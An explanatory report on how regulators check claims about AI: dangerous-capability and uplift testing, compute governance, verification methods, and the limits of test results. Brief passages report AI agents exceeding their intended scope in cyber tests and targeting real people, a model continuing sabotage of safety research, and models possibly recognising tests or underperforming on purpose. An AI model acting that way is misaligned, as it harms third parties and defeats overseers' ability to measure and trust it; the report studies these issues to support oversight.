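# Extreme-risk evaluation, compute governance and verifiable claims about AI systems

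## What regulators need to know, and how claims about AI can be checked

Extreme-risk evaluation, compute governance and the verification of claims are three areas of technical work meant to let regulators, auditors and foreign governments find out whether statements about an artificial intelligence (AI) system are true. Extreme-risk evaluation tests AI models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Compute governance uses the processors that AI runs on to monitor and influence what developers do. Verification gives outsiders evidence about a model or data centre that they could not otherwise obtain, preferably without exposing trade or state secrets.

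### How developers make and run a model

The systems at issue are general-purpose models, which can hold a conversation, write software or analyse data. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by engineers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units in which every connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. A large model has billions or trillions of weights. The weights and the code that runs them determine what the model does, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file.

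Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or sound for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model on narrower data, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. It usually takes far less computation but can change the model's behaviour considerably. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights fixed, to turn a user's input into an output. A single inference needs a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but there are so many users that inference takes up most of the world's AI computing power, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Heavy activity at a data centre therefore does not by itself indicate that anyone is training a model there.

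Both activities consist largely of simple arithmetic on huge arrays of numbers. AI chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do many of these calculations at once. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. In this field, "compute" usually means computing power or the amount of computation a task uses.

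A US executive order issued in October 2023, and since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total. Twenty thousand of these chips running at full speed would need about 58 days. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The largest training runs therefore take place in large, expensive data centres.

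### Why the developer knows more

A developer knows which data went into a model, what safety problems appeared during development and how the model scored on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that developers keep much of this information private, partly to protect intellectual property and security. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public. A sceptic cannot settle a dispute by rebuilding the model, because developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

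Testing the public product helps only a little in checking claims about an AI system. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such tests miss all non-public uses, and that a dishonest company might recognise the tester and behave differently. A model's answers also reveal little about how it was trained.

Developers also lack some of the knowledge that regulators need. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify, because current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not reliable enough. Better disclosure can therefore give regulators only what developers already know. This limit matters most for claims about what a model is unable to do.

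### Five claims and the evidence for them

The main evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, in which testers set the model tasks that would contribute to severe harm, or harmless stand-ins for them. Uplift studies add to this by comparing how well people do at such tasks with the model and with only the resources they already have. The strength of this evidence depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and extra training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. Earlier tests would have underrated it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, argues that regulators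 routinely treat this sort of evidence as more conclusive than it is, and proposes adding narrow kinds of evidence from inside the model.

If a developer states how much compute it used to train a model, an outsider can check the figure against a rough estimate based on the number and type of chips, the length of the run, and the size of the model and its training data. Records that the developer kept during training would be stronger evidence, and an inspector could check them by re-running parts of the work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that parties can verify now or soon. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, still treats evidence of the computation used in training as a direction for future research. The two views are compatible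 if one distinguishes a site's total capacity, which outsiders can estimate from its hardware, from the share used for one particular model.

The evidence for the claim "Our chips are where we say they are" is mostly familiar: sales and shipping records, a registry of chips, site visits and satellite images of the building. Signals from the chips themselves may also help. This claim is among the easier ones to support because chips are physical objects, but confirming their location doesn't show what they are being used for.

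Regulators need to know whether the model now in use is the one that the evaluators tested, because a little further training can undo safeguards and make the old test results inapplicable. A developer could start by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the tested weights, a short fingerprint that binds it to exactly those numbers without revealing them. It would then have to link the running system to that fingerprint. It could use attestation, a report signed by hardware stating what software and data it is running, or a zero-knowledge proof, which would show cryptographically that an output came from the committed weights and reveal nothing else. A third party could also recompute a sample of outputs and compare them with the originals. *AViD Workshop 2026* says this problem appears tractable with current methods. Developers have their own reason to solve it, since the same evidence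 would expose an insider who had tampered with the model.

No single document can establish the claim "No prohibited training is under way here." The verifier has to account for all the relevant chips. Baker and colleagues divide this into two checks: that the declared uses are reported accurately and permitted, and that there are no undeclared uses. Power meters, network monitors and activity logs provide evidence of what known chips are doing, while supply-chain records, intelligence and whistleblowers provide evidence about whether there are other chips elsewhere. A gap in either check leaves the claim unverified, however good the evidence for the other.

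### Provers, verifiers and mistakes

Researchers have borrowed two terms from computer security for the parties to such a check. The prover makes the claim and supplies the evidence, and the verifier needs to find out whether the claim is true. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers two settings: a company answering to its own government, and a state answering to other states or to an international body. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many methods designed for treaties would also serve domestic regulation. A government may well be both the verifier of its companies' claims and the prover of claims about them to other states.

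Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This reasonably describes a firm with a licence to lose or a state with a treaty to protect. It does not describe a party that breaks the rule openly, but in that case the violation is already known and the remaining task is enforcement. A party that refuses inspection falls between these two cases, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a violation.

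A verifier can raise a false alarm against a party that has kept the rules, or miss a real violation. Making a check more sensitive usually reduces missed violations but causes more false alarms, and when violations are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose an inspectorate checks 1,000 sites, two of which are in breach, using a method that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. It should expect about ten false alarms and about two true ones, so about five in six accusations would be wrong.

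For this reason, an alarm has to lead to further inquiry before any penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, and then to a temporary pause of the computing cluster. They also restrict their proposals to activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, partly because it is hard to tell a small violation from statistical noise using sampling and approximation.

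Every piece of evidence also depends on trusting somebody. A signed report from a chip is reliable only if the chip's designer and manufacturer are trustworthy and keep the secret keys safe. If the chip is in the prover's building, the verifier must also assume that nobody there has opened it. An audit depends on the auditor's staff and on the developer having handed over the real model. Whistleblowing depends on employees who know of a violation and are willing to report it. A zero-knowledge proof requires much less trust in people or chips, but it covers only the statement proved. For example, it can show that an output came from certain weights, but not whether those weights are safe. Outside sensors that measure power use require trust in the sensor instead of the chip, and they provide less detailed information.

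Provers may be reluctant to allow inspection, because model weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets and a state may fear that an inspector is also a spy. A method that fully satisfies the verifier is of little use if the prover will never agree to it, which is why much of the research is about ways to answer one question without revealing anything else.

### Where the three tools came from

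The idea that statements about AI should be proved took shape in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Companies were then publishing ethics principles that outsiders could not check. Brundage and colleagues observed that airline passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technology behind an aircraft, not on the manufacturer's publicity. They defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true, a standard that falls short of mathematical certainty. Their recommendations covered institutions (for example, outside audits), software (such as audit trails) and hardware (secure chips and precise measurement of compute). They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified, and that making a claim checkable does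 not by itself give a developer an incentive to behave well.

Shevlane and colleagues focused on the most severe harms, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it has a propensity to do so. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful ends itself. They called evaluation "critical governance infrastructure" because its results were meant to inform decisions to delay a training run, restrict a release or tighten security, though they also called it necessary but not sufficient.

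Shavit observed that a beneficial and a harmful training run can use identical hardware and differ only in code and data. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. He proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could compare with the developer's training records, while governments tracked the supply of chips. He acknowledged that this would miss small training runs, copies of existing models, and the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, many of which lack the necessary security features.

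Sastry and colleagues then made the general case for compute as a point of control, resting it on four properties.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, since the chips come in eight-chip systems that each draw 10.2 kilowatts. Compute is also *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can deny others its use, which is hardly possible with a published algorithm. It is *quantifiable*, because anyone with access can count chips and measure their performance. Its supply is also *concentrated*. At the time of the paper, Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. The paper compared compute with the other ingredients of AI, and with the finished model, as follows.

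| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and each property has limits. An owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and training spread over many places would be harder to spot. Control over who holds a chip does not determine how customers use it over the internet. Operations are easy to count, but the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better algorithms achieve more with the same number. Market shares can change, and export controls give affected countries a reason to build their own supply. The case for governing compute is that it is easier to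 govern than the alternatives, and this case is strongest for the largest training runs. Compute governance largely misses small specialised models, which can also be dangerous.

### Alignment, governance or security

Alignment research usually means trying to make AI systems behave as people intend. Counting chips, signing a model's outputs or confirming which model is running does not make a dangerous model safer. These tools are relevant because safety often depends on what other people do with the information. A company can hold back a model after a worrying test, and rivals who would each prefer to slow down may do so only if they can see the others slowing down too. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives this second situation as one source of demand for the tools. Alignment evaluations are closer to the core of the field because they test for harmful tendencies in the model itself.

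Others would reasonably place most of this work in other fields. Sastry and colleagues describe compute governance as one tool of AI governance, alongside laws and standards. Protecting chips against tampering and managing cryptographic keys are ordinary security engineering, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that verification hardware overlaps significantly with what developers need anyway to defend their models against sophisticated attacks. A company may therefore pay for some of this equipment to protect itself before any regulator or treaty requires it.

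## How tests for dangerous capabilities work

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a description of how some harm could happen and ends with a judgement about how much a model adds to the risk. Evaluators use volunteers in place of attackers and harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and each substitution can make the judgement wrong.

### From a danger to a finding

Tests for dangerous capabilities begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, with what resources and by what route. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two for chemical and biological weapons. It summarises them in its system cards, the reports on tests and risks it publishes with new models. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, the first, CB-1, concerns someone with a basic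 technical background who wants to make a known weapon. The second, CB-2, concerns the development of novel weapons.

Testers then ask where such a person would get stuck. A novice may know the theory but lack laboratory skills, or may be unable to work out why an experiment failed. Anthropic considers rare expert talent the limiting factor for novel weapons. A test that covers only what the attacker can already do reveals little about risk, even if the model gets a perfect score.

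A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. A Claude model reaches CB-1 if it could "meaningfully help" someone with basic training, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace rare experts. Neither short definition contains a number, so testers must choose tasks that stand in for the step where an attacker is stuck. For its earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests, uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and assess its answers.

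Elicitation also affects the result. Testers may use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or let it reason for longer. Even small technical choices can affect scores. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, moved its tests to a different software framework. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of the five models compared scored significantly lower on the same tasks after the move.

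To interpret a score, testers need a human baseline, such as the success rate of people working without the model or the time that experts take. Testers then infer risk from the score, which assumes that the tasks resemble the real obstacle to an attack, that attackers would use the model about as well as the testers did, and that neither weak elicitation nor the model's awareness of the test lowered the score.

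### Why uplift matters more than a raw score

A raw score is the share of tasks that a model completes. Uplift is a difference between two probabilities for the same kind of person:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other resources only)

Researchers often report the risk ratio, which is the probability of success with the model divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means the model has no effect. A model could answer 90% of the questions in a virology exam and provide no uplift if a search engine supplies the same answers. Even a model with a poor overall score could provide substantial uplift if its few successes come at the step where attackers are stuck.

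Suppose an attack has three steps, and a group's chances of completing them are 90%, 90% and 1%. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.81%. A model that makes the first step certain raises the overall chance only to 0.9%, but one that raises the chance of completing the third step from 1% to 5% makes the attack five times as likely to succeed, even though 5% would look like a very poor test score.

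Uplift trials need a control group, which makes them much slower and more expensive than automated tests. Few researchers have run one in a real laboratory.

### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind AI chatbots.) The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

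The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs beforehand. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began.

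The five tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks.

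| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | Risk ratio | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| "Typical" task, estimated afterwards from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

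The trial therefore found no significant difference in its main result. This does not show that LLMs had no effect, because the interval runs from a reduction to about a quarter up to a 2.6-fold increase. So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

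Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. The LLM group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also estimated an 85.5% probability that LLMs helped at all on a typical task, but they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

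The trial also found a gap between how well models do on exams and how much they help in the laboratory. Models available in mid-2025 already beat experts on some written biology tests, but they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows manual technique better. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to the model.

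These results do not rule out dangerous uplift from the models of late 2026. Even for the models the trial covered, they are consistent with a twofold effect. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Later models may make fewer of the sequence errors that held people back, and novices may become better at asking for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder than the trial. Six months passed between the last session and publication, so a trial run this way will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

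### Cyber: staged attacks on practice networks

Testers can get closer to the real activity in cybersecurity, because they can build a computer network for a model to attack. The simplest exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to reach a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades these challenges by difficulty. No model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025, but AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

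A real attack requires dozens of such steps across several machines, which can take human experts days or weeks. AISI therefore built two larger exercises, called cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes them: "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Testers record how many steps the model completes and how often it finishes the attack. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each doubling of the computation available during an attempt improved performance by a roughly constant amount, and performance had not levelled off at the largest budget.

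Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview AISI tested completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the corporate attack, and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial attack, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times in ten.

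Ten attempts are too few to rank models. Six successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the difference between six and three could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is firmer evidence of a new ability, because a single completion shows that a model can do the task.

These networks were small and had no active defenders, and AISI gave the models their initial access, so the results do not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. In other respects, the results probably understate the danger. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and expected models to do even better with more. Newer models are also stronger. On its own cyber tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in later system cards that Mythos 5.1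 matched or beat Mythos 5 on these tests, and that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1.

Cyber ranges measure what a model can do alone, whereas uplift is how much the model adds to what a person can already do. A model that completes a 32-step attack saves an expert intruder time, but it could give someone with no hacking skills nearly everything they lack for the steps after the initial break-in.

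These tests can also be dangerous. The trade publication Mobile Europe reported that AI agents went beyond what AISI had intended in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, and that some of this activity targeted real people and organisations.

### Autonomy and AI research: the time horizon

A model that could do long projects without supervision might carry out AI research itself, and so speed up the arrival of more dangerous models. METR's main measure of this ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

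METR first has people attempt a set of software and research tasks. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, participants had up to eight hours and earned extra pay for speed or success. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful participants' times. Leaving out the people who gave up or ran out of time probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

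METR then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)])

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the term in square brackets is zero and the probability is one half. With a horizon of 320 minutes and an illustrative *β* of 0.6, the model would complete about 80% of tasks that take people 64 minutes and 20% of those that take 27 hours. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

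METR's January 2026 estimates included the following:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

A second curve describes how the horizon of the best models grows over time. If the horizon is *h*₀ on some date and doubles every *T* days, then *d* days later it is *h*₀ × 2^(*d*/*T*). METR put *T* at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. These figures depend on the choice of tasks. METR's previous, smaller set of tasks gave 165 days rather than 131 for the period since 2023.

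By late 2026 the tasks were too short to measure the best models well, so a single measured figure would be misleading. Extending the 131-day trend for a year from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gives about 37 hours, roughly a working week. The 89-day trend gives more than 90 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to check these extrapolations. Its January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of the set, called for tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days.

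In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. AISI had the same difficulty with its time horizons for cyber tasks, which it sets at 80% success. Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had restricted the model's token budget.

METR has since relied more on other evidence. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026). In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.

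Another approach is to measure the effect on the developer's own work, which is closer to uplift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant autonomy threshold. The measurement alone cannot settle the dispute, because the estimate is close to a doubling and its upper end is well above that.

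### What a run of failures can rule out

One success proves that a model can do a task, but failures only let testers put an upper limit on how often it is likely to succeed. That limit depends on how many times they tried.

Suppose the true chance of success is *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

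(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model fails all n independent trials of a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is about 5% after 60 failures and about 1% after 300. The approximation is less accurate for small n, and the exact bound after ten failures is about 26%.

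A 5% success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can retry quickly and at little expense, and can tell when an attempt has worked. Such an attacker would have a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. Many cyberattacks meet these conditions, but biology fits them less well because each attempt may take weeks and require expensive materials.

The formula also assumes that every trial provides new information. Sixty runs might consist of ten attempts at each of six tasks. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the testers in effect have only six trials, and the bound on its success rate for new tasks of the same kind rises to 39%. However many trials the testers run, the bound does not apply to other kinds of tasks or to a model that has since gained better tools.

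### How a result meets a threshold

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company published the first version in September 2023 and can revise it. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research. Each threshold is fixed before a particular test but may differ from the one used for the previous model, so a regulator comparing two determinations has to check that both used the same version of the policy.

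The biology determinations of 2026 all reached the same conclusion, with varying confidence. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

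In September, Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the biology and chemistry tests, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Relying on comparison is reasonable for two similar models, but it becomes risky over a long series of releases, because many small improvements can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming.

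The evidence on Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes from its system card, was mixed. Participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare-earths scenario. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how novel an idea was and which technical details mattered, and concluded that it remained below CB-2.

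The decision therefore gave more weight to poor judgement than to time saved. That fits a threshold about replacing rare experts, whose value lies largely in their judgement. But the evidence for the decision is thin. The estimates of time saved came from graders and participants, not from a control group. If all 16 people in a scenario had worked separately and none had succeeded, the formula above would still allow a success rate as high as 17%. Some worked in teams, so there were fewer than 16 independent trials. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* raises the related concern that most of Anthropic's case about Mythos 5.1 rested on the model's failures in labour-intensive exercises like these.

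Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had crossed the threshold, but he asked what higher score would have done so. He also expected that somebody would eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses, producing a step change. He wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." His doubt is well founded. People can find new techniques for using an existing model, as they did with step-by-step prompting for GPT-3, and such a technique could make an earlier determination wrong without any new release.

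A developer that published a number in advance would answer his question about the trigger but would still need to use judgement. In a test of how well an AI agent could run a covert influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associated with one of its manipulation thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and because the targets were simulated. Both reasons are sound, but they also show that a model can reach a numerical trigger and its developer can then decide that the test was not good enough to count.

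*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, defined by which bottlenecks a model has removed. Anthropic already strengthens safeguards before a model reaches CB-2, so many practical decisions are made in this middle range. A regulator would learn which obstacles an attacker still faces, which is not clear from the label "below CB-2" that Anthropic has applied to every model from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.

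## Why a test result can mislead

One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it with the prompts, tools and computing budget the testers used. To rule the ability out, testers would have to try every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might use later. Repeating the same test helps little, because the 3/*n* bound on the success rate applies only to the conditions tested.

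Successes also need checking, because a model may have guessed the right option in a multiple-choice exam, seen the answers during training, or cheated. Testers can often tell whether a success was genuine by reading the record of the run, but they can't tell from records of failed runs what a better test would have found.

### What tests can support

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities and, with enough effort from evaluators, assess certain risks of misuse. They argue that current tests cannot establish an upper bound, reliably forecast the abilities of future models or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. They conclude that evaluations are valuable but should not be the main way of ensuring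 safety.

Misuse is worth treating separately from the risk of a model acting autonomously. A skilled tester can stand in for an attacker, because both try to get as much as possible out of the model. This doesn't work for an autonomous system, where the risk depends on what the model does when no one is directing it.

One reply is that a regulator rarely needs an absolute upper bound, because it only needs to know whether a particular model will stay below a threshold until the next review, given the tools people are likely to have by then. In a call for research proposals in early 2025, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy set a similarly limited aim of "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets".

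Testers can pursue this aim by eliciting as strongly as they can and then adding a safety margin for what they missed. Let *s* be their best score, *g* an allowance for gains from better prompts, tools and further training, and *T* the score at the threshold. The model passes if

*s* + *g* < *T*

Suppose the threshold is 60% and better techniques raised the scores of earlier models by up to 15 percentage points in the year after release. A cautious tester might double that figure and add 30 points to a new model's score. A model that scores 20% would pass with an adjusted score of 50%, but one that scores 35% would fail with an adjusted score of 65%, although its measured score is well below the threshold.

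The weak point is the allowance, *g*. Testers estimate it from past models, and the gain from a new technique could exceed it. It also has to be much larger if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them when a better technique appears. The calculation also assumes that the model did not underperform on purpose.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to identify and justify all the assumptions behind their tests. Under this proposal, development would halt if a developer could not justify them or if the tests revealed unacceptable dangers. Barnett and Thiergart's argument still implies that tests cannot guarantee safety, but tests could support a temporary decision about one model whose developer keeps control of the weights. Such a decision is easiest to defend when the model's measured ability is far below the threshold. That was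 no longer clearly the case in Anthropic's 2026 judgements about biology.

### Ability and disposition

Dangerous-capability evaluations test a model's ability, while alignment evaluations test its disposition, meaning what it tends to do.

In both ability and disposition tests, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. One harmful act shows that a model will sometimes behave that way, while a clean record covers only the situations the testers tried. However, testers can coach a model to do its best on an ability test, but coaching it in a disposition test would change the disposition they want to measure.

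In one set of tests, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted to sabotage safety research. It called this encouraging but insufficient, because it had tested a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had recognised the tests and behaved differently as a result. Mythos Preview also continued sabotage already under way at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

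### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation mostly affects tests of ability, making models look less capable than they are. When the benchmark FrontierMath first appeared, leading models solved fewer than 2% of its very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI later reported 25% for o3. As Open Philanthropy noted, o3 used significantly more computation during the test, so the two scores do not show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from the extra computation.

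The best remedy is for testers to try at least as hard as a capable attacker would, and to measure how much each increase in effort improves the result. They can run the model with several budgets and sets of tools and plot the scores. If the curve flattens, they have some reason to think they are near the limit for those methods. If it is still rising, their best score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's results on practice cyberattacks were lower bounds, because performance had not levelled off at the largest budget.

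Testers can also give the model extra training on similar tasks. Open Philanthropy listed open questions about such methods, including whether extra training reliably corrects under-elicitation, how the gains vary between models, and which new techniques should trigger a fresh evaluation. Strong elicitation gives a reasonably good estimate of what attackers could do with known methods, but is much less useful for estimating what someone might do with a method nobody has found yet.

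Tests of disposition suffer less from this problem, because they are usually meant to show how the model behaves without special effort. But they can mislead in a similar way if they cover too narrow a range of scenarios and miss the one in which the model would misbehave.

### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September.

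The best models can score at or near the maximum on a new test as soon as it is introduced. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

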